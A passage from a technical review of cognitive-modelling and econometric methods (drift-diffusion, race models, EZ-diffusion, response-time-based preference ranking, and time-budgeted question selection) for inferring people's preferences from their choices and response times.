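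A race model gives each option its own running total, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. The racing diffusion model, which *CogFormer* (2026) describes, has independent accumulators and works for any number of options, whereas the two-boundary model handles only two.

Races also differ from the drift-diffusion model when there are only two options, because response time in a race depends on how good the options are as well as on the gap between them. Without noise, a total that grows at speed 4 reaches a threshold of 1 after 0.25 units of time, and one that grows at speed 3 takes 0.33. If both speeds rise by 4, the winner needs only 0.125 units, although the difference between the speeds is the same.

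The leaky competing accumulator is a related model in which the totals also decay and suppress each other. Ritz and colleagues found that it described their deadline data better than the best diffusion model, even though it had 8 parameters instead of 14. They then fitted diffusion models to choices simulated from it. The fitted boundaries were lower when the options were valuable, although the simulation had no mechanism for lowering them. Echenique and colleagues, however, found that a diffusion model outperformed a log-normal race model on choices between money now and money later.

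### A test that allows any boundary

In *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, which appeared in its final form in 2020, Fudenberg and colleagues test whether a diffusion model with a boundary of any shape could have produced a person's answers to one question. Let $p(t)$ be the share of answers at time $t$ that favor the preferred option. The odds formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = 2v\,b(t)$$

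so the drift and the choice frequencies together determine the boundary. The drift comes from the earlier argument that the average final total equals the drift times the mean decision time, or $E[z\,b(T)] = vE[T]$. Substituting for the boundary gives the revealed drift and the revealed boundary:

$$\tilde v = \sqrt{\frac{E[I(T)]}{2E[T]}}, \qquad \tilde b(t) = \frac{1}{2\tilde v}\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}$$

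where $I(t) = (2p(t)-1)\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}$ measures how one-sided the choices at time $t$ are. One-sided choices and fast decisions both raise the revealed drift.

Suppose the faster half of a person's answers take 0.5 units of time on average and favor one option 88% of the time, while the slower half take 1.5 units and favor it 73% of the time. If we treat each half as a single point in time, the revealed drift is 0.70 and the revealed boundary falls from 1.42 to 0.71. Assuming a constant boundary would give a drift of 0.66, so the simpler assumption changes the drift estimate only slightly in this example.

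The revealed boundary reproduces the choice frequencies automatically, so the test has to use the decision times. The researchers simulate many decisions with the revealed drift and boundary, then compare the number that end in each of several time intervals with the number in the data. A large mismatch counts against every model with a constant drift and a symmetric boundary. With several pairs of options, all pairs must also share the same boundary, and the drift between A and C must equal the drift between A and B plus the drift between B and C.

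Fudenberg and colleagues tried the test only on simulated data. For each of three processes, they generated 500 datasets of 1,000 answers each. In one of these, the Poisson process, the person is equally likely to decide at every moment, however long they have waited. The table shows how often the test rejected the diffusion model at the 5% level, depending on how flexible a boundary it allowed.

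| Process behind the data | Constant boundary | Straight line | One bend | Two bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, constant boundary | 5% | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Diffusion, falling boundary | 100% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Poisson process | 100% | 98% | 70% | 28% |

(The middle columns describe the curve fitted to choice frequencies over time, from which the boundary follows.)

The test easily detected that a falling boundary was not constant. But with the most flexible boundary, it failed to reject the Poisson process 72% of the time, even with 1,000 answers to the same question. Few preference studies could ask anyone the same question that often. The method also works poorly when non-decision time varies from answer to answer. The researchers suspect that nobody can separate this varying time from the boundary without restricting the boundary's shape. Because they analyzed no real choices,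 their results don't show whether people follow a diffusion model.

### Which checks to make, and in what order

Most preference datasets are too small for that test, but plots can reveal the departures that matter most.

1. Look for inattention by plotting each person's response times in order and checking whether the fastest answers are close to random. In online polls by Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, 164 unsupervised workers answered in 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 for 42 supervised students. The less popular item won 30% of the time among the workers and 21% among the students. More varied tastes could explain the closer votes, but not so easily the speed. If guesses come in runs, a model like that of Bian, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*,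 can help, because it lets people switch between engaged and lapsed states.

2. Plot choice frequency and mean response time against a separate measure of preference strength, such as ratings. If response times don't fall as preferences get stronger, as in some of the datasets that Hellmann and Pachur analyzed, there is little reason to use a diffusion model to measure strength.

3. Among questions of similar strength, compare the speed of choices for the preferred and less-liked options, and the consistency of fast and slow answers.

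4. Compare pairs of good options with pairs of mediocre ones at the same preference strength. If people choose faster between good options, try an attentional or race model.

5. Fit the simple model and simulate response times from it. If the simulation produces too many very slow answers, try a falling boundary.

6. Fit the alternative that the plots suggest, then test the fitting procedure on simulated data with known parameters. It should recover those parameters and prefer the model that generated the data. Ritz and colleagues found that their comparison leaned toward falling boundaries even when the simulated boundary was constant. The bias was only about a tenth as large as the difference they found in the real data, so their conclusion survived.

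7. Compare the preferences that the two models estimate, and how well each predicts choices that the analyst held back.

If the estimates and predictions from the last check barely differ, the simple model is good enough for estimating preferences, even if it describes the response times badly, as the diffusion model did in some of Hellmann and Pachur's datasets.

The required accuracy of the estimates depends on their use. A shop that only needs to rank products can tolerate an error that makes every strong preference look 20% weaker. An assistant weighing a safe option against a gamble may not be able to tolerate that error, because its decision depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between options. The simple model is also risky when people faced different deadlines, or when some pairs contain much better options than others, because either can change response times without changing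 preference strength.

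## Inferring preferences from response times without a diffusion model

Diffusion models require the analyst to specify a boundary, a starting point and a form of noise. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that people answer faster when the utility difference is larger. They then examine when choices and response times together show which option has the higher utility.

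### Why the more popular option may have lower utility

In a random utility model, each option's total is its utility plus random noise, and a person picks the option with the higher total. The noise averages to zero, so the true utility difference is the average of the noisy differences. The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model with symmetric noise, meaning that a deviation toward one option is as likely as an equally large deviation toward the other. The option chosen more than half the time has the higher utility if the noise is symmetric, but may not if the noise is skewed.

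Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The person values an amount $m$ at $m^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ varies between occasions and is equally likely to be any value from 0.4 to 1.4. The lottery is worth $20^\alpha/20$ and the safe payment is worth 1, so the person picks the lottery only when $\alpha$ is above 1, which is 40% of the time. But the lottery can be worth as much as 2.31 more than the safe payment, while the safe payment is worth at most 0.83 more than the lottery. On average, the lottery is worth 0.05 more.

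An analyst who saw only the choices and assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the safe payment has the higher utility. Without that assumption, the analyst couldn't tell from the choices which option has the higher utility. Unless one option is chosen every time, some skewed noise distribution would produce the same choice frequencies even if the other option had the higher average utility.

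### The condition and its proof

Let $D$ be the utility of option $x$ minus that of option $y$ on one occasion, including noise. The person picks $x$ if $D$ is positive and $y$ if it is negative, and takes time $r(|D|)$ to choose, where $r$ is a decreasing function. The analyst does not need to know the shape of $r$.

Let $P_x(t)$ be the share of all answers that choose $x$ by time $t$, and define $P_y(t)$ in the same way. The main theorem is that if $P_x(t) \ge P_y(t)$ for every $t$, then the utility of $x$ is at least as high as that of $y$.

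The proof takes a few lines. A choice of $x$ comes within time $r(s)$ exactly when the noisy difference in its favor is at least $s$. So $\Pr(D \ge s) = P_x(r(s))$, and likewise $\Pr(D \le -s) = P_y(r(s))$. The mean of $D$ is the integral of the first probability over all positive $s$, minus the integral of the second:

$$u_x - u_y = E[D] = \int_0^\infty \big[P_x(r(s)) - P_y(r(s))\big]\,ds$$

If $x$ is never behind, the integrand is never negative, so the utility difference isn't either.

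The formula also explains why the method gives a ranking and not a scale. If every response time corresponded to a difference twice as large, the integral would double, but the choices and times would be the same. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) points out that an analyst who knew $r$ could recover the whole distribution of noisy differences. However, nobody observes $r$ directly.

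### An example that fails

Suppose a person answers the same question 100 times, always in either one second or three.

| | Choices of $x$ | Choices of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 second | 10 | 30 |
| Within 3 seconds | 60 | 40 |

Option $x$ is chosen in 60 of 100 trials, but $y$ leads by 30 to 10 among choices made within one second, so the condition fails. Suppose that these fast choices each reflect a utility difference of 3 and the slower ones a difference of 1. The 10 fast and 50 slow choices of $x$ then add up to 80, and the 30 fast and 10 slow choices of $y$ add up to 100, so $y$ has the higher average utility. If a fast choice reflects a difference of only 1.5, the totals are 65 and 55, and $x$ has the higher average utility. Both interpretations fit the assumption that larger differences give faster answers, so the data don't determine which option has the higher average utility.

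If only 10 of the 40 choices of $y$ had been fast, the condition would have held, because each option would have been chosen 10 times within one second, and $x$ would have led 60 to 40 within three. Choices of $y$ would still have been slightly faster on average, since a quarter of them would have been fast, compared with a sixth of the choices of $x$. The condition allows $y$ to be somewhat faster when a clear majority of choices are for $x$, but not when choices are evenly split.

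In the lottery example the condition fails in both directions. The person would choose the lottery in all of the fastest fifth of answers, but would choose the safe payment more often overall. The method therefore reveals no preference. This seems right, because an average over changing tastes depends on the units used, which makes it debatable whether this person prefers the lottery. If we measure the lottery's value on each occasion by the sure payment the person would find equally good, the average is about 0.88, less than the safe payment of 1.

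### How much the condition reveals

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any random utility model with symmetric noise satisfy the condition in favor of the better option, and so do data from a drift-diffusion model with a constant or falling boundary. Given enough data, an analyst who believes one of these models would therefore lose nothing by using the condition. With a constant boundary, choice and response time are independent, so the condition favors whichever option is chosen more often.

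It reveals less in real data. Benkert and colleagues report that it reveals a preference in slightly over 60% of the stochastic choices in Clithero's snack data, meaning those where a person's answers to the same question varied. Without response times or an assumption about noise, none of these choices would reveal a preference. When there are few answers, chance alone can break the condition, so the failures in the rest do not show that the noise was skewed.

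If the order of the response times is unrelated to the choices, as in the simple diffusion model, the chance of passing is given by the classic ballot problem. When $x$ wins by $m$ answers to $n$, the probability that it is never behind during the count is $(m-n+1)/(m+1)$. This is 38% for 12 answers to 8 and 76% for 16 to 4. More repetitions at the same ratio don't help, because the first few answers can still favor $y$. For 1,200 to 800, the probability is 33%. The analyst therefore has to smooth the two curves or test whether $y$'s early lead is larger than chance would produce.

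### What can mislead it

A constant non-decision time does not affect the condition, because it delays both curves equally, but it does bias the diffusion-based estimators. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that if the condition holds without noise, adding independent noise to the response times cannot make it fail.

However, such noise can hide a failure. If distraction causes most of the variation in response times, fast choices of $y$ are hard to detect, and the condition comes close to checking only which option was chosen more often. The analyst would then believe the result was safe from skewed noise, even though the response times provided little test for it.

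The method also assumes that people act equally fast on a difference of a given size, whichever option it favors, but habits can violate this. The person described earlier, who has no preference but whose running total starts closer to one boundary, chooses that boundary's option more often than the other within any given response time. A strict preference would be wrongly inferred from the condition. Swapping the options' sides does not remove a bias toward, say, the default option.

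For defaults, Benkert and colleagues use two versions of a question, the first pushing people toward $x$ and the second toward $y$. They assume that the two versions push a truly indifferent person equally hard, so that person picks $x$ in the first and $y$ in the second, taking the same time $t^*$ in both. If the push does not change the order of people from the strongest supporter of $x$ to the strongest supporter of $y$, everyone who truly prefers $x$ picks it within $t^*$ in the first version, and everyone who truly prefers $y$ picks it within $t^*$ in the second. An analyst can therefore find $t^*$ by looking for the time at which these two shares add up to 100%. In an experiment that also included a neutral version, the method predicted the neutral choices more accurately than other published methods.

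### Pairs nobody has observed

Without assumptions about noise, the only way to rank an unobserved pair is by transitivity. If the data reveal that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, then they prefer $x$ to $z$. Transitivity cannot rank two options if all we know is that the person prefers both to the same reference option.

Such pairs can be compared if the noise is symmetric. The median noisy difference then equals the true utility difference, so half of the answers to "$a$ or the reference?" are choices of $a$ with a noisy difference larger than the true one. These are the fastest choices of $a$. The time by which choices of $a$ make up half of all answers to that question therefore measures preference strength, and a shorter time means a larger utility difference.

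Suppose a person answers each question 20 times, choosing $a$ over the reference 16 times and $b$ over the reference 12 times. The relevant times are those of the tenth-fastest choice of $a$ and the tenth-fastest choice of $b$. If these are 1.4 and 2.0 seconds, the person prefers $a$ to $b$. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani stress that comparing means or medians is not valid in general, because the right percentile depends on how often each option won. In this example it is the 62.5th percentile for $a$ and the 83rd for $b$. (The simple diffusion model gives the same ranking if the boundary is the same for both questions, since a higher drift makes choices of $a$ both more frequent and faster.)

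If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the data also predict how often $a$ would be chosen over $b$. A choice of $a$ within 2.0 seconds means that $a$'s noisy lead over the reference was larger than $b$'s true lead. This has the same probability as $a$ being chosen over $b$ in a direct choice. So if 13 of the 20 answers were choices of $a$ within 2.0 seconds, the prediction is 65%.

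The ranking correctly predicted 80.7% of choices between unobserved pairs in Clithero's snack data, a somewhat higher share than in Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's lottery datasets. The predicted frequencies were off by an average of 24 percentage points, about three points more than those of Clithero's fitted diffusion model.

### How much data each pair needs

These methods need whole distributions of response times, so people have to answer the same question repeatedly. People saw each pair 12 times under each of four conditions in one lottery dataset, and 20 times in all in the other. Even so, when someone nearly always chose the same option, there were few response times for the other one. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani smoothed the distributions, but where someone had picked an option only once, they had a single response time and had to set the amount of smoothing by hand.

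Using one option as a reference and comparing the others only with it keeps the number of questions manageable. With ten options and 20 answers per pair, comparing all 45 pairs would take 900 answers, while comparing the reference with the other nine takes 180. But even 20 answers per pair is far more than a typical reward-modeling dataset has.

### Testing for a utility scale

A utility-difference model can be tested even with one answer per pair if choices and times are free of noise. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *Response Time and Utility*, ask when utilities $u$ and a decreasing function $f$ exist such that, whenever a person chooses $x$ over $y$ in time $t(x,y)$,

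$$f(t(x,y)) = u(x) - u(y)$$

Obviously, someone who chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ must choose $x$ over $z$ faster than they make either of those choices, because the gap between $x$ and $z$ is the sum of the other two gaps. Another requirement applies across separate sets of options. Suppose a person chooses chocolate over an apple in 1 second and the apple over celery in 2, while choosing wine over beer in 1.5 seconds and beer over water in 2.5. The shorter times imply that both steps from chocolate to celery are larger than the matching steps from wine to water, so the person should choose chocolate over celery at least as fast as wine over water.

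For a finite set of options with every pair observed, Echenique and Saito replace these requirements with a single condition on cycles, which are sequences of options that start and end at the same one. In a utility-difference model, the gains and losses in utility around a cycle must cancel out. In some cycles, each loss can be matched with a different gain that took no longer to choose, and is therefore at least as large. If one of those gains was chosen strictly faster than its matched loss, or a gain is left over, total gains exceed total losses, so the data cannot come from a utility-difference model. When some pairs are missing, a stronger version of the condition serves the same purpose.

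With unlimited options, this approach can recover a utility scale. If a person takes equally long to choose $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$, the two utility gaps are equal, so the gap between $a$ and $c$ is twice as large as either. Long chains of equal steps work like marks on a ruler, and Echenique and Saito prove that the utilities are then unique except for their unit and zero point. A finite dataset contains too few such chains to determine the scale, although it can still rule out many sets of utilities.

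Echenique and Saito describe the restriction to deterministic choices and times as an important limitation. Because the test doesn't allow for noise, one distracted answer can create a forbidden cycle, so a failed test may reflect an ordinary lapse rather than a mistake in the theory. Using only the order of response times is still attractive when nobody knows the function linking them to preference strength, and Kaufmann and colleagues base a method for training reward models on this idea.

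### Survey answers

In a survey, each person usually answers once, so the variation comes from differences between people instead of repeated choices. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) applies the same logic to questions about happiness. If 60% of one group and 50% of another say they are happy, the first group need not be happier on average, because the happy people in the second group might be much happier than those in the first. Skewed noise creates the same problem in repeated choices.

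Response times can help compare the average happiness of two groups if happier people are quicker to say that they are happy, and unhappier people quicker to say that they are not. Suppose that, at every point in time, the share of the first group that has answered "happy" is at least as large as the share of the second, and the share that has answered "unhappy" is no larger. Then the share of people above any given level of happiness is at least as large in the first group, so its average happiness is at least as high. The condition would fail if 30% of the second group but only 20% of the first had answered "happy" within two seconds. Consistent with the assumption about speed, Liu and Netzer found in an online survey that people who answered faster approved more strongly of the answer they selected.

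The comparison assumes that a given level of happiness produces the same speed in both groups, which is doubtful if one group is older or reads more slowly. Benkert and colleagues correct for this by dividing each person's response time by the time they took on a neutral question, such as one about their background. This adjusts for general slowness, but not for slowness specific to questions about feelings.

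They then used Liu and Netzer's survey to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. Answers alone can't establish this, because people might compress their reports at the top of the scale. Using response times, they clearly rejected the hypothesis that each extra amount of income adds more happiness than the last, but not the hypothesis that it adds less. This test compares the sizes of the gaps between group averages, not just the order of the averages, so it requires stronger assumptions about how happiness is distributed or how it affects response speed.

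*Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the approach to comparing how much different groups like something, and also uses response times to estimate biases in how people answer.

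## Estimating one person's preferences and choosing the next question

Suppose a person compares tea with coffee 20 times, chooses tea every time, and takes 0.48 units of decision time on average. A choice-only estimator takes the logarithm of the odds, which are 20 to 0, so the estimated preference is infinite. Dividing mean choice by mean decision time instead gives an estimate of 1/0.48, or about 2.1.

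Infinite estimates are common when preferences are strong. Someone with a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1 has a mean decision time of 0.48 and picks the preferred drink 98.2% of the time. If asked 20 times, this person would have about a 70% chance of giving the same answer every time.

Wagenmakers and colleagues, who introduced the EZ-diffusion model in 2007, avoid the problem by replacing a frequency of 100% with $1 - 1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of answers. This treats the person as having chosen coffee in half a trial. Twenty identical answers then count as 97.5%, which gives log-odds of 3.66, while a hundred would give 5.29. The estimate therefore depends on how often the experimenter asked. Everyone who chose tea all $n$ times also gets the same estimate, even though their decision times could still distinguish them.

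The ratio has a sampling error of its own. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, gives a large-sample formula for it. With $n$ answers, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{a\sqrt{n\,E[T]}}$$

For the tea drinker, this error is about 0.32 if the boundary is 1, so the data are consistent with ratios from roughly 1.4 to 2.7. Halving the error would take 80 answers.

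### What the ratio leaves open

The ratio described earlier estimates $v/a$. If the boundary $a$ is the same for every question, this estimate is enough to rank one person's options and so to identify, for example, their favorite drink.

But the ratio doesn't measure how strong the preference is relative to the person's noise. A person with a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1 has a mean decision time of about 0.48, and so does a person with a drift of 4.2 and a boundary of 2. The first would choose coffee about once in 56 trials and the second about once in 20 million, so twenty choices of tea would be unsurprising from either person.

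The spread of the decision times can distinguish the two cases. The standard deviation is 0.32 for the first person and 0.16 for the second, because a stronger drift makes the path to the boundary more predictable.

### Estimators that also recover the boundary

The EZ-diffusion model uses this spread. Let $p$ be the frequency of the preferred option and $L$ its log-odds, which equal $2av$. Combining this with the formula for the variance of the decision time gives

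$$v = \left[\frac{L\,\big(p - \tfrac12 - p(1-p)L\big)}{\text{variance of the times}}\right]^{1/4}, \qquad a = \frac{L}{2v}$$

For the tea drinker, a corrected frequency of 97.5% and a response-time standard deviation of 0.32 give an estimated drift of 1.93 and an estimated boundary of 0.95, close to the true values of 2 and 1. A constant non-decision time doesn't change the variance, so the analyst can use the raw response times.

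The correction for unanimous choices still limits the estimate, because it caps the log-odds at 3.66 with 20 answers. For the person with a drift of 4.2, whose response times have a standard deviation of 0.16, the estimate would be only 2.7. Variances are also sensitive to distraction. If one of the tea drinker's 20 answers had taken 3 units instead of about half a unit, the EZ estimate of the drift would fall from 1.93 to 1.37. The ratio of mean choice to mean time would fall less, from 2.1 to 1.65.

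The analyst can also find the drift with the square-root formula described earlier, which combines the ratio $v/a$ with the log-odds. Li and colleagues attribute it to Chiong and colleagues, who published a study of mobile advertisements in 2024. The formula gives the tea drinker a drift of 1.95. It uses the mean of the decision times and doesn't need their variance, but the analyst has to know the non-decision time.

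Chiong and colleagues used field data from an advertising company whose users saw an advertisement before deciding. They adapted the diffusion model to this sequence and fitted it by simulation, adjusting the parameters until the simulated data resembled the real data. According to Echenique and colleagues, the resulting estimates differed systematically from those of a standard logit model.

Estimates made one pair at a time can contradict each other. Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 93%. The log-odds are about 1, 1 and 2.6, but if each reflects a difference in utility, the first two should add up to the third. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) corrects this before estimating anything else. For each pair, it averages the direct log-odds with the indirect log-odds obtained by going through each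 other option. The results here are 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4, which do add up.

The decision times then determine the boundary. In the notation used here, each pair's mean time should equal $a^2\tanh(x)/x$, where $x$ is half the adjusted log-odds. Each pair therefore gives an estimate of $a^2$, and the researchers average these estimates. If the mean times in the example are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the boundary is about 1, and the drifts are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. The calculation takes microseconds, while fitting a diffusion model to a group of people in the usual way can take hours or days.

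Berlinghieri and colleagues tested the method on options with known values so they could compare the estimated utilities with those values. In one dataset, 20 people learned by experience how often each of six Japanese characters led to a reward, then chose between every pair of characters eight times per session. In the other, 70 people chose between arrays of colored squares worth different amounts of money. On average, estimated utility rose linearly with the probability of reward in the first dataset and rose with the amount of money in the second, slightly more steeply at higher amounts.

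Assuming the correct utilities are straight lines, the method was significantly more accurate than logistic regression for the colored squares but not for the characters. It was no more accurate than a hierarchical diffusion model fitted to the whole group. The method estimates the spacing of the utilities entirely from the choices and uses response times only to set the overall scale, so these results are not evidence that response times improve the spacing. The method therefore has the same trouble with strong preferences as choice-only estimators, and Berlinghieri and colleagues note that at least some pairs must have produced mixed answers.

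### Fitting every response time

An analyst can choose the parameters that make all the individual choices and response times most likely, rather than reducing the data to averages. This full-likelihood approach uses the shape of the distribution of times, and it can include a biased starting point or a drift that varies between answers. It takes more computing time, and estimating the extra parameters reliably usually requires more data per person.

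Hierarchical Bayesian models need less data from each person. They assume people's parameters come from a common distribution, and they estimate that distribution together with each person's parameters. Someone who gave only ten answers gets an estimate close to the group average, while someone who gave 500 gets one that depends mostly on their own data. Hellmann and Pachur used a hierarchical model for their 14 datasets on risky choice. The approach is less suitable when a system has to choose its next question while the person waits, and it can make an unusual person look too typical.

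These methods still need a formula that connects an option's features to its utility. When no obvious formula exists, a Gaussian process can learn the connection by assuming that similar options have similar utilities. Shvartsman, Letham and Keeley (2023) explain in *Response Time Improves Choice Prediction and Function Estimation for Gaussian Process Models* that the usual fitting methods need to compute and differentiate the likelihood, which is hard to do for the diffusion model. They replace that likelihood with a standard skewed distribution that has three parameters.

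*Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences* (Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues, 2024) adds a second approach that stacks several Gaussian processes. On three real datasets covering perception and preferences, their models were better than the baselines at estimating the underlying values and predicting new choices.

An analyst can also drop the diffusion model. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) estimates one decision maker's preferences by treating each response time as a draw from a distribution, such as a gamma distribution, that depends on the difference in value between the options. This approach is flexible, but the analyst has to choose how the value difference affects response time, whereas in the diffusion model that relation follows from the decision process.

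| Method | What it uses | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | Choice frequency, mean decision time | $v/a$ | No absolute scale |
| EZ-diffusion | Choice frequency, mean and variance of response times | Drift, boundary, non-decision time | Needs many repetitions; sensitive to outliers |
| Square-root formula (Chiong and colleagues) | Choice frequency, mean decision time | Drift and boundary | Needs a correction when choices are unanimous |
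| Berlinghieri and colleagues | Choice frequencies and mean times for three or more options | Utilities and one shared boundary | Times don't affect the relative utilities |
| Full likelihood or hierarchical Bayesian | Every choice and time | All parameters of the chosen model | Slow |
| Gaussian process | Every choice and time, and the options' features | A smooth utility function | Relies on an approximate likelihood |

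### Learning from questions asked once

Most of these estimators need several answers to the same question. But a shop might describe its products by price and size, and ask about each pair only once. Echenique and colleagues combine such answers by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits. For one answer $z$ with decision time $T$, the loss is

$$\frac{T}{2}\,g^2 - z\,g$$

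where $g$ is the model's prediction of $v/a$ for that question. Averaged over many answers to one question, this becomes $\tfrac12 E[T]\,g^2 - E[z]\,g$. Its slope with respect to $g$ is $E[T]\,g - E[z]$, which is zero when $g = E[z]/E[T]$. The best prediction is therefore the ratio from the tea example, and the loss never requires the analyst to divide by a single decision time.

For the drift-diffusion model, the loss also follows from the likelihood. The logarithm of the joint density of choice and time is $avz - v^2T/2$, plus terms that do not involve the drift. Substituting $v = ag$ gives

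$$a^2 z g - \frac{a^2 T}{2}\,g^2 = -a^2\left(\frac{T}{2}\,g^2 - z\,g\right)$$

When the boundary is fixed, minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the drifts. The loss omits terms that depend on the boundary, so it can't be used to estimate the boundary. To predict response times as well as choices, an analyst needs the boundary from another source, such as a logistic regression on the choices, which estimates the drift multiplied by the boundary.

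Suppose someone buys wine by its rating, and the drift is $w$ times the difference in rating points. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

$$\frac{w}{a} = \frac{\sum z_i x_i}{\sum T_i x_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the rating difference in question $i$. The person compares wines that differ by 1, 2 and 3 points, chooses the higher-rated one each time, and takes 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 units of time. The estimate is 6/8.3, or 0.72. Logistic regression on the same three choices has no finite solution, because a larger weight always makes three correct predictions look more likely. The same thing happens with several features whenever some set of weights predicts every choice in the data.

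Echenique and colleagues prove that when the drift is linear in the features, a simple procedure that updates the weights after each answer predicts drifts with an expected squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of answers. This holds even when some features nearly duplicate each other, which usually makes regressions unstable. The guarantee does not extend to the individual weights. If expensive wines always have high ratings, we can predict choices well without knowing whether the buyer cares about price or rating.

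The loss remains valid when the starting point varies randomly around zero, because this variation cancels in the ratio. The loss is then no longer equivalent to the likelihood, which would be very hard to calculate and would require the distribution of starting points. The researchers also apply the loss to a race model by replacing $g$ with the ratio that model predicts.

### A test on money now or later

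Echenique and colleagues tested their method on data that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. In that data, 100 people each answered about 141 questions, choosing between a smaller sum immediately and $10 after a delay. Echenique's team fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so.

| Model | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model, choices and times | 6.3% |
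| Diffusion model, choices only | 7.5% |
| Log-normal race model, choices and times | 12.2% |

This is a fair test of whether response times help, because both diffusion models describe choices in the same way and the choices they predict come from real people. Using response times reduced errors from 3.0 to 2.5 per person, out of 40 choices. There was little room for a larger improvement, because each model had only two weights to estimate, one for money and one for delay, and 100 choices are plenty for that. A test with 10 or 20 choices per person would better show how much response times help when answers are scarce.

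The race model's error rate was nearly twice that of the diffusion model fitted to the same data. The researchers had fixed two of the race model's parameters at zero, including the correlation between the speeds of the two accumulators. They report that other versions did not predict much better.

For most people, estimated patience was also higher when the model used response times. The researchers used the two weights to calculate each person's discount factor, the share of a reward's value that remains after a unit of delay. Including response times raised it for almost 90% of people. Because the model with response times predicts better, Echenique and colleagues infer that the standard choice-only method slightly underestimates patience. But an advantage of half a choice per person is weak support for that inference. Anything that slowed answers to one kind of question, such as the arithmetic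 of comparing delays, could also have shifted the weights.

The model predicts response times less well than it appears to, because it overestimates how much they vary. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the simple diffusion model were correct, with a boundary of 1, the figure would be about 83% at a drift of zero and 79% at a drift of 2. Non-decision time would explain the difference, because it raises the mean without adding much spread, and the fitted model has no term for it.

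### Which questions are most informative

With choices alone, an experimenter learns most from questions whose options are neither too close in value nor too far apart. In the wine buyer example, with a true weight of 1 and a boundary of 1, the drift equals the difference in rating points. An answer's information about the weight equals its information about the drift multiplied by the square of the rating difference, because a larger difference magnifies the effect of the weight. The last three columns show the combined information from choice and time divided by the total response time, for three non-decision times.

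| Rating difference | Per answer, choice alone | Per answer, choice and time | Per second, no non-decision time | Per second, 0.5 s | Per second, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.93 | 4.00 | 1.96 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 2.99 | 9.00 | 3.59 | 0.56 |

Without response times, the best questions have a difference of about 1.2 points, where the buyer picks the higher-rated wine 92% of the time. To find them, the experimenter would already need a good estimate of the weight. Once times are recorded, larger differences are always better, and the 3-point question goes from the least informative in the table to the most.

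Non-decision time narrows this advantage because it takes up a larger share of the total time on lopsided questions, where decisions are short. Without non-decision time, a second spent on the 3-point question yields 36 times as much information as a second spent on the half-point question. The factor falls to 22 with half a second of non-decision time and to 14 with five seconds, as for short texts.

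The calculation assumes that the drift keeps growing in proportion to the rating difference and that the experimenter knows the non-decision time. Both assumptions are least safe for very lopsided questions, where a small error in non-decision time produces a large error in the drift. Differences of 2 or 3 points are therefore safer than differences of 10.

It also assumes that the options share features. If every wine has a utility unrelated to the others, a question about one wine provides no information about the rest, and a large rating difference doesn't make the answer more informative. Questions should then be compared by how much information they provide about a single drift. As calculated earlier for half a second of non-decision time, a close question provides more of this information per second than a lopsided one. Response times make lopsided questions much less wasteful, but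 close questions are still better to ask.

### Choosing questions against the clock

Li and colleagues built these ideas into a system that has to find a person's favorite option within a fixed amount of time. The system knows each option's features and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them, but does not know the weights or the boundary. Their algorithm works by elimination:

1. Divide the total time into phases, and hold back a few seconds in each so that a slow answer does not exceed the budget.
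2. Assign each possible question a probability. The probabilities minimize the largest variance among the estimated utility differences between the remaining options.
3. Draw questions at random with these probabilities until the phase's time runs out.
4. For each question, calculate the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time, and fit the feature weights to these ratios by linear regression.
5. Keep the options with the highest estimated utilities, for example the top half, and start the next phase with those.

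The last option left is the recommendation. The budget is in seconds rather than questions, so a person who answers quickly gets more questions.

When people answer each question several times, minimizing the quadratic loss is equivalent to running the regression in step 4 with each question weighted by the total time spent on it. Li and colleagues instead weight each question by its number of answers, which gives too much influence to lopsided questions, whose ratios are less precise. With a boundary of 1 and equal numbers of answers, the ratio at a drift of 3 has nearly three times the variance of the ratio at a drift of 0.5. The bound they prove on the estimation error therefore depends on the shortest mean decision time among all the questions. Weighting by total time would make each question's influence depend on its own mean decision time.

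Very fast answers also exaggerate ratios based on few answers, as explained earlier. At a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1, the exaggeration is about 2% with 20 answers per question and 9% with five. The quadratic loss avoids this too, because it adds up the times before dividing.

The algorithm may have few answers to work with. With 17 snacks, a budget of 100 seconds and the settings that Li and colleagues chose for one dataset, subtracting the reserve leaves two phases of 40 seconds each. If an answer takes 1.2 seconds on average, the first phase has room for about 33 answers, or two per snack. The algorithm then keeps three snacks and compares them in the second phase.

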